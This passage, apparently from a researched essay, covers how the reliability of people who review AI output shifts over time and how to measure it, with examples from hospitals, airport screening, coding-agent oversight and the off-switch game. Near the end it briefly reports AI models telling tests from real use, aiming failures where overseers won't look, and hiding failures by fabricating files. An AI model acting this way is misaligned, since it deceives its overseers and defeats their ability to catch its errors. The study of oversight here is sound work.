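Labels that don't depend on anyone's judgement would break the loop. Sühr and colleagues recommend having outside experts verify diagnoses or following up with patients, and at a minimum training only on cases where the decision is probably correct. In screening, selective feedback is again a problem. Women whom the radiologist recalls can have a biopsy, but if the radiologist and the AI both miss a cancer, the scan is recorded as healthy until the cancer causes symptoms.

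Labels that AI has influenced can also be hard to identify. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) trained language models on mixtures of conference reviews and AI-generated ones. The researchers call the conference's own reviews "official" instead of "human", because some reviewers may have used AI without disclosing it. A hospital that doesn't record when a radiologist had the AI switched on would have the same difficulty with its old readings.

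### Evidence from hospitals

Most research on retraining in medicine concerns a related loop, in which the model's predictions change patients' outcomes instead of clinicians' labels. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson et al., 2020) shows that a new risk score can be miscalibrated if the old score influenced treatment during data collection. Suppose 40% of patients with a symptom would deteriorate without treatment, and a hospital treats patients whose predicted risk is above 30%. Treatment halves the rate to 20%. A model retrained on these records predicts a 20% risk, so the hospital stops treating these patients and the rate returns to 40%.

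Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, estimated the size of this effect for CHARTwatch, a model that has predicted deterioration in patients at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and checked charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts, and whether they agreed was associated with what they did next. The researchers then simulated retraining with rates based on these observations. Each round lowered the AUC by less than two percentage points, but the losses added up over time.

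One remedy that has been tested is to leave out of the retraining data patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate, since treatment may have saved them. This may reduce the contamination, but it also removes the false alarms, which the next model needs to learn from. An estimate of a clinician's reliability would have a similar problem. If she raises an alarm and her treatment prevents the deterioration, a simple comparison with outcomes counts her alarm as false.

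At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, a model changed a clinician's judgement before anyone used it for care. According to the hospital's *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, the nurse practitioner Mandy Rickard read kidney ultrasounds and oversaw the model, which predicted which children had a serious obstruction. The model was in a silent trial, in which researchers record predictions without letting them inform treatment, but Rickard gradually learned to anticipate its output. Over three years, the share of children she sent for invasive scans fell from 80% to 58%. The team attributed the drop to her exposure to the model and considered it an improvement.

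This is one clinician without a comparison group, and a lower scan rate doesn't by itself establish that her decisions were more accurate. But the example matters for any developer who takes a human baseline from a silent trial. Rickard made each decision without advice on that case, so her decisions would appear in the records as unaided, although by then she had learned from the model. A new model trained on those decisions would partly learn from the old one.

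## Measuring human reliability while people adapt

Once people have used an AI system for a while, their "accuracy without the AI" can mean how well they do today when the system hides its output, or how well they would do today if nobody had ever installed it. The nurse practitioner in Toronto read each ultrasound without advice, but she had already learned from the model, so her records measure only the first.

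The gap can be large. The invented radiologist had an unaided accuracy of 0.84 before her hospital installed the AI and 0.78 two years later. Suppose the AI caused the whole fall and her aided accuracy is still 0.90. If the hospital hides the AI's answers on some scans, it will find that they raise her accuracy by 12 percentage points. But she is only six points more accurate than if the hospital had never installed the AI. The other six points make up for accuracy she lost by using it. Anyone asking whether the system was worth buying needs to know how accurate she would have been without it, and nobody can now measure that by testing her.

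### Deployment as an intervention

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, treat switching a system on as an intervention in a causal model. Let D be 1 if people see the system's predictions and 0 if they don't, and let Y be the outcome of interest, for example 1 if the radiologist is right. The deployment effect of a model θ is

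τ(θ) = E[Y | do(D = 1, θ)] − E[Y | do(D = 0)].

The "do" means someone sets D to that value, as in an experiment. The retraining effect is the same kind of difference between a new model and the old one, with both in use.

Boeken and colleagues prove that records from one setting can't identify the outcome in the other without further assumptions. Two causal models can produce the same data with the system on but different outcomes with it off. The two radiologists rated at 0.6 are an example of this problem, since their records looked the same but only one of them would have improved under a higher estimate.

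The simplest solution is to collect outcomes with and without the system by switching it off at random. Where that is unethical or impractical, Boeken and colleagues use an intermediate variable, typically the action a person takes. Suppose doctors who see a risk prediction treat 80 of 100 similar patients. If 20% of the treated patients and 40% of the untreated patients deteriorate, that makes 24 in all. The hospital also asks each doctor for an intended decision before revealing the prediction, and finds that they would have treated only 50. At the same rates, 30 patients would have deteriorated, so the deployment effect is six fewer deteriorations. Before deployment, a hospital can instead show the prediction to one doctor and record what that doctor would prescribe, while a second doctor, who hasn't seen it, decides the actual treatment.

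The calculation is valid only if, for patients with the same recorded features, the outcome depends on the system only through the recorded action. It goes wrong if doctors working alone would pick out the 50 sickest patients from unrecorded signs, because the two rates would then describe different kinds of patient. The hospital would have to record those signs too. Boeken and colleagues concede that this requirement can be restrictive, and nobody can test before deployment whether it holds.

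If it does hold, the method can catch a bad update before it is deployed. In the paper's simulated example, a first model reduces the share of bad outcomes from about 50% to about 3%. A second model, retrained on the resulting records, underestimates the risk because the first model prevented so many bad outcomes. The method estimated that deploying the second model would raise the share of bad outcomes by 47 percentage points.

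Human accuracy is in one respect easier to handle than patient outcomes, because reading a scan doesn't change whether the patient has cancer. If follow-up eventually reveals the truth, the radiologist's answers before seeing the AI's are enough to calculate her unaided accuracy. But this is her accuracy now, after two years of using the system. In the causal model, outcomes depend on whether the system is on in the current period, not on how long it was on before. Estimating what her accuracy would be if she hadn't used it requires comparable radiologists who haven't had the system, for instance because the hospital group introduced it at different sites in random order.

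Few developers seem to collect such data. Boeken and colleagues cite a review of medical AI devices that US regulators approved between 2015 and 2020. Most of the studies it found were done before deployment, and hardly any were done after.

### Random cases without AI

A hospital can track reviewers' current unaided accuracy by hiding the AI's output on a random sample of cases. The sample has to be random because reviewers who choose which cases to do without AI will probably pick easy ones.

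The main obstacle is the number of cases. Suppose a developer wants to know whether the share of errors that reviewers catch has fallen from p₁ to p₂ between two periods. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (the test's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm. With p̄ as the average of p₁ and p₂, each period must then contain about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

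errors. For a fall from 90% to 80%, this is (0.990 + 0.421)²/0.01, or 199.

| Fall in detection | Errors needed per period | Cases per period if 1% contain an error | Cases per period with errors planted in 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 62 | 6,200 | 1,550 |
| 90% to 80% | 199 | 19,900 | 4,975 |
| 90% to 85% | 686 | 68,600 | 17,150 |

(The last column counts only the planted errors.)

A reviewer who checks 100 cases a day, 5% of them without the AI, encounters one error in those unaided cases every 20 working days. She would take about 17 years to encounter 199 errors this way. Pooling 40 such reviewers shortens this to 100 working days per period, but the pooled figure could hide a steep fall in the reliability of a few of them.

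Hiding the AI also means that reviewers miss more errors. If they catch 95% of errors with it and 85% without, they will miss about 20 more in a period with 199 errors. Someone also has to establish independently which cases contained an error, or the misses will go undetected. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes ways of monitoring a system without such a hold-out sample, but these need stronger causal assumptions because they rely on data that the model has already influenced.

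A test that counted only caught errors would also give a perfect score to a reviewer who flags everything. Gan and Gan therefore recommend scoring false alarms as well and calculating d′, which measures how well someone tells errors from correct work. In their illustration, reviewers working alone catch half of all errors and wrongly flag 5% of correct work. A test with 100 errors and 100 clean cases estimates their d′ of 1.645 with a standard error of about 0.25. This is precise enough to show that they fall short of a 90% detection target, but not to detect a single period's loss of skill, which would lower their detection rate from 50% to about 45%. Adding 300 clean cases reduces the standard error to 0.16, because the main source of error in d′ is estimating a low false-alarm rate from few clean cases.

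Small tests also cause problems when a developer uses them to estimate how fast skill fades. The natural method is to regress each person's score on their previous score, but random error in the earlier score makes the relationship look weaker than it is. If people keep 85% of their skill per period, but only 70% of the variation in test scores reflects real differences between them, a simple regression will give an estimate of about 60%. Gan and Gan propose splitting each test into two halves and using one half to correct for random error in the other.

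They also suggest running the automated checker alone on the same cases. In their model, d′² adds up across independent sources, so people with a d′² of 2.71 and a checker with 6.25 should reach 8.96 together. If they reach only 7, the missing 1.96 is the loss from overlap between the two sources or from people deferring to the checker. Measuring the checker separately would also make it possible to detect that it has begun to fail, from a drop in its score, before anyone notices an outage.

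### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports make up for the shortage of natural errors by testing security officers with planted threats. Threat image projection inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the images of real passengers' bags. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether the system planted one. If it did, the officer checks the image again with the planted threat removed.

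In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million planted threats that 728 officers at a European airport saw over four years. The system planted threats in 2.9% of bags, so an officer would see 199 in about 6,900 bags. Officers had to see about 100 planted threats each before 70% of the variation between their scores reflected real differences between good and weak officers, which is acceptable for comparing groups. For decisions about individuals, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 80%, which took 214 planted threats on average.

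The number of planted threats needed grew over time, from 93 to 189 for the 70% standard, because average scores rose and left less room for officers' scores to differ. In the last half-year, 82% of officers hadn't seen enough planted threats to meet the 80% standard. Buser and colleagues can't say how much of the rise in scores was real improvement. Officers may have gained experience, or they may have come to recognize the stored images. The airport replaced at least a tenth of those images each year.

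To check the scores against real threats, Buser and colleagues used 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to smuggle prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers passed 79% of them. An officer whose score on planted threats was one standard deviation higher had almost 1.5 times the odds of passing, enough to raise the pass rate from 79% to about 85%. The scores therefore predict who will find real items. But officers caught a larger share of planted threats than of real ones, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that an officer finds 90% of real threats. Covert tests are more realistic, but tested officers averaged only 2.5 each in four years, too few to measure individuals.

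Planted threats can also look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 officers to rate 600 images containing planted threats. After correcting for how they sampled the images, they found that 34% showed a visible artefact or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of images with threats projected onto loose items in a tray, but 8% of those with threats projected onto bags. EU rules require remedial training for officers who score too low, which gives officers a reason to learn what planted threats look like. If officers who found 70% of planted threats, realistic or not, learned to spot every unrealistic one, their score would rise to about 80% without any improvement in finding real threats.

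The scores also leave out false alarms. The system counts the bags that officers reject, but many of those contain a large bottle of liquid or break some other rule, so Buser and colleagues couldn't work out how often officers saw a threat that wasn't there. Scores could therefore rise because officers became more willing to raise the alarm.

The same method works for people who review AI output, provided the planted errors resemble those the AI misses. If the AI flags a planted error, the test is little evidence of whether the reviewer would have found it alone. Cancers that the AI missed and that follow-up later confirmed would make better test cases than artificial tumours.

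Planting errors in 4% of cases reduces the sample needed to detect a ten-point fall from 19,900 cases to about 5,000. It also makes errors about five times as common, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people who search for rare targets look at fewer of the objects in each image, answer "nothing there" faster and raise fewer false alarms. Airports plant threats partly to counteract this. A company that plants errors for a one-month audit will therefore measure people while they are unusually alert, and detection may drop again afterwards. The measurement stays valid only as long as the company keeps planting errors.

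### Handing over cases to gather evidence

A deferral system can also gather evidence by giving a person some cases that it would normally decide itself. Suppose a reviewer was right on 75% of cases at her last test and the model is right on 80%, so the system sends her nothing. Sending her a random 2% of 10,000 cases would give the developer 200 answers, enough to estimate her accuracy with a standard error of about three percentage points. If she is still at 75%, she will make about ten more errors on those cases than the model would have. If she has since recovered to 85%, the developer will probably notice.

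This works only if her recovery doesn't depend on how many cases she gets. The 200 answers measure how accurate she is while receiving 2% of the work. If she would need 1,000 cases to regain her skill, the estimate from the sample will stay at 75%. To learn how accurate she would be with a full caseload, the developer has to give her or some of her colleagues a full caseload for long enough that their skill could recover.

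*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) builds random exploration into a system that learns as cases arrive, while experts come and go and their accuracy changes. The system gets feedback only on whether the answer it chose was right. It usually takes the option with the highest score, but in a share γ of cases it picks uniformly at random among all possible answers and available experts. With two possible diagnoses, one radiologist and γ at 6%, it sends an extra 2% of cases to the radiologist at random and gives a random diagnosis in another 4%. A hospital could hardly accept the random diagnoses. Where the true outcome becomes known anyway, it could randomize only which cases go to the radiologist.

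Dang and colleagues prove that the average extra loss per case, compared with the best fixed linear rule, shrinks at least as fast as one over the cube root of the number of cases. With 1,000 times as many cases, the bound on the extra loss is a tenth as large. The experts' accuracy may change in any pattern, as long as the pattern is fixed before the system makes its random choices. The result therefore covers a radiologist who tires in the afternoon whatever the system does, but not one who loses skill because the system stopped sending her cases.

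In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026), the system also learns to correct an expert's answers. Suppose a pathologist's estimates of tumour content are on average ten points too high, with a random error of five points. Her mean squared error is 10² + 5² = 125, so a model with a mean squared error of 64 looks better. Once the system subtracts ten from each of her estimates, her mean squared error falls to 25. But while the system is still learning the correction, her corrected answers look poor, and it may stop asking her before the correction is useful. Montreuil and colleagues therefore give extra credit to experts whose corrected accuracy is still uncertain.

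AI estimates of human reliability assume that asking for an answer doesn't change it, just as a forecast doesn't affect the weather. A pathologist might break this assumption by improving. If someone tells her that she estimates too high and she stops doing so, the system still subtracts ten from her estimates, and the squared error returns to 125 until the system relearns.

### Following an expert who tires

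Mou and colleagues test what a system gains by tracking changes in an expert's accuracy. Their rule hands over case x at time t when

P_t(M_t = Y | X = x) ≥ max over y of P(Y = y | X = x).

This rule differs from the original deferral rule only in t, a case's position in a working session. One version learns a separate deferral score for each position. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one case to the next and takes the expert's last observed result as input.

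In their first experiment, Mou and colleagues simulated experts whose accuracy over sessions of 50 images followed the curves of three real people who had labelled small photographs. They compared the recurrent version with an ordinary deferral system that ignores time. The table gives the gain in percentage points.

| | First annotator | Second annotator | Third annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated answers, with feedback | 3.3 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
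| Simulated answers, no feedback | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| The annotators' real answers | 3.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The last row replays the 200 answers that each annotator actually gave, and the smallest gain there could be due to chance. In another experiment, a simulated radiologist's accuracy followed a pattern from a study of fatigue over the working week. The researchers exaggerated this pattern to make the methods easier to tell apart. The average AUC for finding abnormalities on chest X-rays rose from 0.79 to 0.84.

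The system did almost as well without any feedback on the expert (second row of the table), so most of the gain came from knowing the usual shape of a session. Knowing this shape helps with fatigue, which follows a similar course every day. A decline over two years with an AI happens only once, so the system has no earlier curve to learn from and must rely on feedback. When Mou and colleagues gave the first annotator an unexpected temporary drop of 15 points, feedback contributed about 0.6 points.

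The preset accuracy curves also leave out any benefit from rest. A radiologist might recover sooner if a system took over cases when she tired. Mou and colleagues mention work by Zhang and colleagues that lets accuracy depend on how many cases a person has handled. Mou and colleagues also warn that employers could use the records of experts' accuracy to monitor individual workers, which would give those workers a reason to game the records.

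### Testing whether the system causes the change

None of the methods so far separates a decline that the system caused from one that would have happened anyway. Gower-Winter and colleagues designed a detector called CheckerBoard to do this. It divides incoming cases into groups by some feature and ignores the evidence about each case. For a block of, say, 1,000 cases, it predicts "yes" for every case in one group and "no" for every case in the next. It swaps these predictions with each new block. If predicting "yes" for a group attracts more cases of that kind, the group's share will grow in the blocks where it receives that prediction and not in the others. Drift from outside causes is unlikely to follow the swaps.

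On simulated data, CheckerBoard usually found strong effects, and outside drift didn't affect it much unless outside changes came faster than the swaps. It raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs. It failed completely on a credit card dataset in which only 0.17% of cases were fraud, so it may also fail on tasks where errors are rare. Gower-Winter and colleagues had no real data with known performative drift, so they added the drift to existing datasets.

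A standard detector of rising error rates found nothing in these simulations because the feedback made the model's predictions more accurate. CheckerBoard became less sensitive when it shared the cases with a working model. If that model influenced the data, detection was noticeably worse even when the model handled only a quarter of the cases. The model soon pushed the data to a stable point, after which there was no more drift to detect. A hospital that starts testing two years after deployment may therefore miss the drift.

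The detector's biggest drawback is that it needs deliberately wrong predictions. In a milder version for reviewers, the system could send all the cases of one kind to half of them for three months, then to the other half for the next three. If accuracy changes with the caseload, the system is causing at least part of the change. This would work for attention and effort, which recover quickly. Skill may not recover within three months, and then the first period would affect the results of the second.

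*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) offers a related test of whether predictions change outcomes, and describes how to repeat it at regular intervals for monitoring. The test gives only a yes or no answer, so a developer would still need to measure the effect's size and direction. Repeating any such test also raises the chance of a false alarm. If that chance is 5% each month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%.

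### Choosing how to present advice

People's accuracy depends on how a system presents its advice, and a developer can choose that presentation. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides for each case whether to ask a person, what to show that person, and how to combine the person's answer with the AI's. It learns from past records what tends to follow each combination of choices, then picks the combination with the lowest expected loss, counting the person's time as part of the loss.

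The camera-trap experiment shows what such a system could learn. People were most accurate, at 61.9%, when told only that the AI had deferred, and the model was right on half of the photographs. If asking a person carries a penalty of 0.05 errors, the best choice is to ask and reveal only the deferral, since 0.619 minus 0.05 is still above 0.5. If the penalty is 0.15 errors, the model should decide alone. Gao and colleagues designed their method so that changing the penalty doesn't require retraining.

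The method performed about as well as the alternatives, or better, on a simulator fitted to real human-AI interactions, on recorded interactions between radiologists and an AI, and on house-price predictions. Its guarantee requires past data covering the presentations under consideration, so someone must already have tried each one on real people. The method also treats people's response to a given presentation as fixed. A reviewer who sees the same message on every case for a year could well stop noticing it, but the system would keep choosing that message based on old records.

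### Deciding first and required practice

Boeken and colleagues propose recording a person's intended decision before the prediction appears, which could also become a permanent way of working. If a reviewer records an answer on every case before seeing the AI's, every case contributes to the estimate of her unaided accuracy. The reviewer who checks 100 cases a day would then encounter 199 errors in 199 working days instead of 17 years, and she would still have the AI's help before making her final decision. Comparing her first and final answers would also show how often she switches and whether she is right to.

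Collecting an unaided first answer takes time, and the answer is informative only if the reviewer makes an effort. If she knows she can revise it later, she might enter a quick guess, and her measured unaided accuracy would then be too low.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer also gives the final answer only limited protection. In the experiment with secretly shifted mammogram ratings, wrong ratings misled radiologists almost as often when they saw them after making their own reading as when they saw them before. The people who judged sad and happy faces always answered before seeing the AI's answer, but still absorbed its bias over a few hundred trials. Recording people's first answers would reveal this acquired bias if someone compared those answers with the truth rather than with the AI's answers.

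Required practice is meant to keep the skill itself from changing, and Gan and Gan describe the rules in two professions. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts per quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who doesn't must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Every operator also takes an annual operating test. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

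These rules measure the amount of practice but don't guarantee that it is the right kind. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, a government auditor found that the regulator was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots did so. Gan and Gan suggest that organizations that rely on human checking adopt a minimum amount of unaided work, periodic unaided tests and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the share of errors that people must be able to catch, not on a number of hours.

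A practice requirement can also keep an estimate from becoming self-fulfilling. In the earlier example, the system rated a radiologist below 0.75 and stopped sending her scans, and her reliability fell to 0.6 and stayed there. If a rule guaranteed her enough scans to keep her at 0.8 whatever her rating, the next review would show that she was better than the AI, at 0.75, and the system would send her the rest. The requirement slows the hospital's work and means doing the practice cases without the AI's help, but those cases can also serve as the random sample for measuring her.

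### When people won't work without AI

All of these comparisons need people who are willing to work without the AI. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, has found such people increasingly hard to recruit. Between February and June 2025, it ran a study of experienced software developers in which each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Tasks done with AI took 19% longer. In August 2025 it began a larger study, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the new data give an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI.

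Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made developers more selective. Some also ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while waiting for them, so it was hard to record how long each task took.

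Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% overall. If the developer keeps three of the five that benefit out of the study, the study will measure a saving of 14%. The actual estimates were an 18% reduction in time for developers from the first study (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and a 4% reduction for new recruits (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). METR thinks both probably understate the benefit.

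METR is considering several changes to the design. More people might comply if the experiments were shorter and better paid. Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but would be less like their real work. Randomizing developers instead of tasks would reduce task selection, but it would require more participants for the same precision and make it even harder to recruit people who dislike working without AI. METR also plans to use questionnaires and records of ordinary work.

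The study measured speed, but the same kind of refusal would distort a measurement of accuracy. Suppose half of a hospital's radiologists still have an accuracy of 0.84 when reading alone and the other half have fallen to 0.72, for an average of 0.78. If half of the second group decline to read without the AI, the measured average is 0.80. The bias grows as more people depend on the system, which is when the hospital most needs the figure. Reactor operators can't decline their annual test and keep their licence. A hospital that wants to know in five years how well its radiologists read alone will find it easier to require unaided sessions from the first day than to introduce them once people dread them.

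## Oversight that assumes a stable human baseline

Keeping a human in the loop, so that a person checks or approves what an AI system does, is a common recommendation for making AI safe, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. The argument for relying on it has four premises:

1. Reviewers caught a known share of the AI's errors in a test.
2. They will work in deployment as they did in the test.
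3. Errors in deployment will resemble those in the test, in kind and frequency.
4. All of this will stay true as the AI improves.

If the premises hold, a developer can calculate a limit on the risk left after review. Suppose an AI agent takes 100,000 actions, 1% of them harmful, and reviewers catch 90% of the harmful ones. Then 100 get through. If a new version halves the number of harmful actions, the same calculation, which still assumes a 90% catch rate, gives 50. But if reviewers now catch only 60% of them, 200 get through, twice as many as before.

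The developer may well think the opposite has happened, because the record includes only the harmful actions that reviewers caught, and that number falls from 900 to 300. A developer who still assumes a 90% detection rate will conclude that there were about 333 harmful actions in total.

| | Old AI | New AI, as the developer reckons | New AI, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 1,000 | 333 | 500 |
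| Caught | 900 | 300 | 300 |
| Get through | 100 | 33 | 200 |

The miss rate quadruples here while the error rate only halves. In the earlier example, the miss rate also quadrupled, but errors fell fifty-fold, so the better AI still reduced the total harm. If there are 500 harmful actions, reviewers have to catch at least 80% of them to let no more than 100 through. Without any assumption about the reviewers, all 500 could get through.

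### From the test to the job

Planting errors is a good way to measure what share of them reviewers catch, because the tester knows how many there were. With 200 planted errors, a detection rate of 90% has a standard error of about two percentage points. But that rate is an average over the errors the tester chose to plant.

The choice of which defects to plant can greatly change the measured detection rate. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in another third, and had a silent defect, which passed those checks, in the rest. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%, but the rate was 8% on one task and 75% on another. A tester who planted only defects like the easier one would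 have measured a detection rate about nine times as high, for the same people, as a tester who planted only defects like the harder one.

A developer can report a separate rate for each kind of error and base the limit on the worst rate. This is safer, but the limit may be too loose to be very useful, and this approach can't cover errors that nobody thought to plant.

It is reasonable to expect reviewers to do at least as well on the job as in a test, because they have more at stake and they learn. In the coding study, participants saw how their first three solutions had done before starting the second round, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. They went beyond the required check about 92% of the time in both rounds, but in the second their checks were better aimed and they were better at recognizing what the results meant. So a baseline from a single test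 could be too low.

On the job, however, reviewers rarely get a report on what they missed, and they see long runs of correct output. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 attempts came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, one success undoes most of the alertness that a failure produces.

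Developers also can't count on reviewers to say when they are unsure. Participants left 43 silent defects unfixed, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many defects participants fixed, but skill in Python did. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. If good reviewing depends on skill in the underlying task, losing that skill would lower the detection rate, however familiar the reviewer is with the tool.

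Developers can keep planting errors during deployment to measure how often reviewers catch them, instead of assuming that reviewers will work as they did in the test. Each measurement then sets a limit on risk that holds only until the next one.

### Less care or better-aimed care

In February 2026, Anthropic published data on how users' supervision of Claude Code, its agent that writes and runs code on a user's computer, changes with experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with about 5% for new users.

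Anthropic's interpretation is that users change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each step beforehand and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Another possible interpretation is that people stop checking once they trust the agent.

The two rates fit either reading because they don't show which steps people interrupted. Suppose 10 of 1,000 steps are harmful and an experienced user interrupts 90. If those 90 include eight of the harmful steps, the user is choosing well when to interrupt. If they include only one, the user has done no better than someone who interrupts at random. Automatic approval may also have risen because some users changed a default setting they never liked, or because people who stay for 750 sessions trusted the agent more from the start.

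Later figures give some support to both readings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents. This looks like well-aimed care, since a plan contains decisions on which the user has a view and most single actions are routine. (A rejected plan needn't contain an error, of course. The user may just want something else.)

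The company also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers who were saving their attention for risky requests should have caught a clearly dangerous command, so this result favours the less flattering reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem approval fatigue.

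The testers were not working on their own projects, and would probably have been more careful with their own files. Those who had already seen 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case fatigue doesn't explain the whole fall from 17% to 5%. Anthropic was also arguing for its alternative, a mode in which an automated classifier reviews each action instead of the user. That mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and since August 2026 it has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans.

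Users probably give their attention to plans and finished results, and very little to single commands. This is sensible if nearly all commands are safe. But a developer who measured how well these users catch bad plans would learn almost nothing about how many dangerous commands they would stop.

### Errors unlike those in the test

A developer can make test errors resemble real ones by drawing them from the AI's past mistakes and continually adding new ones. This works well for a system that changes slowly. But developers also fix the mistakes they know about and add automated checks, so the errors that still reach a reviewer are the ones those fixes and checks missed.

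Anthropic's experiment gives a rough idea of how much this can matter. Its classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers had refused 5% of those (six commands), compared with 15% of the commands the classifier blocked (137 of 937). A developer who applied the testers' overall refusal rate of 13.6% to those 116 commands would have expected people to catch 16. Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

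These testers saw every request, without the classifier screening any out first. People reviewing only what the classifier let through would see fewer requests, which might make them more attentive, but they would also know that each request had already passed a check.

An AI may also make different errors in deployment because it can tell it is no longer being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Mitchell and colleagues worry that an agent that can predict what its overseer won't inspect could choose plans or explanations that confine its failures to those areas. They cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files. Such errors would be harder to catch than a random sample of past mistakes.

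The best reply is to audit a random sample of deployed actions, with reviewers who have ample time and haven't seen the first reviewer's decision. Such an audit doesn't require guessing what the errors will look like. It takes a lot of reviewer time, though, because harmful actions are rare, and even careful auditors will miss some.

### When the AI improves

A good defence of the last premise is that it needn't be exactly true. A better AI makes fewer errors, so reviewers can catch a slightly smaller share of them without raising the total harm. Reviewers also have more time for each doubtful case if there are fewer. In the model of verification capacity described earlier, the organization with the strongest checker let its staff's skill decline and still missed fewer errors over the long run.

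But people also give a better AI more to do. Suppose the new version takes 400,000 actions instead of 100,000, and 0.5% of them, or 2,000, are harmful. Even if reviewers still catch 90%, they miss 200, as many as when detection fell to 60%. To catch 90%, they would have to review four times as much material with the same care.

Software development seems to be going this way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. It also finds that in leading open-source AI projects, code output has grown while human review comments per line have fallen. Comments per line are a weak measure of care, since good code needs fewer of them. But human attention per line must eventually fall if the amount of code keeps growing and the number of reviewers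 doesn't.

A developer can handle this by treating each new version as a new system and measuring the reviewers again before giving it more freedom. Bodkin and colleagues propose a stricter rule for companies that use AI to build AI. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. The audit tests understanding and doesn't measure a detection rate, but someone who can't explain how a piece of code works is poorly placed to find a subtle fault in it. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety regime for leading AI developers that requires such a demonstration before work can continue.

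### The off-switch game

In the cases so far, a reviewer's decision to stop the AI has always taken effect. An estimate of human reliability can also affect whether an AI has a reason to let itself be stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act immediately without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can allow the action or switch the robot off.

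If the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the person allows the action when it is good and prevents it when it is bad. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either.

Real people make mistakes, and a simplified version of the game shows what follows. Let the action be good with probability p, which is at least one half. A good action gains 1 and a bad one loses 1. The person judges correctly with probability r. The expected results are:

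- acting at once: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1
- switching off: 0
- waiting: pr − (1 − p)(1 − r) = p + r − 1

Waiting is at least as good as acting if p + r − 1 ≥ 2p − 1, which simplifies to r ≥ p. In that case, waiting is also at least as good as switching off. With p at 0.8, acting is worth 0.6. Waiting is worth 0.7 if the person is right 90% of the time, and 0.5 if she is right 70% of the time. This is the deferral rule from the first section, applied to the off switch.

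Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic kind of noise, in which people err mostly on actions that matter little. They describe the robot's belief about the action's value by a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two choices is then

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

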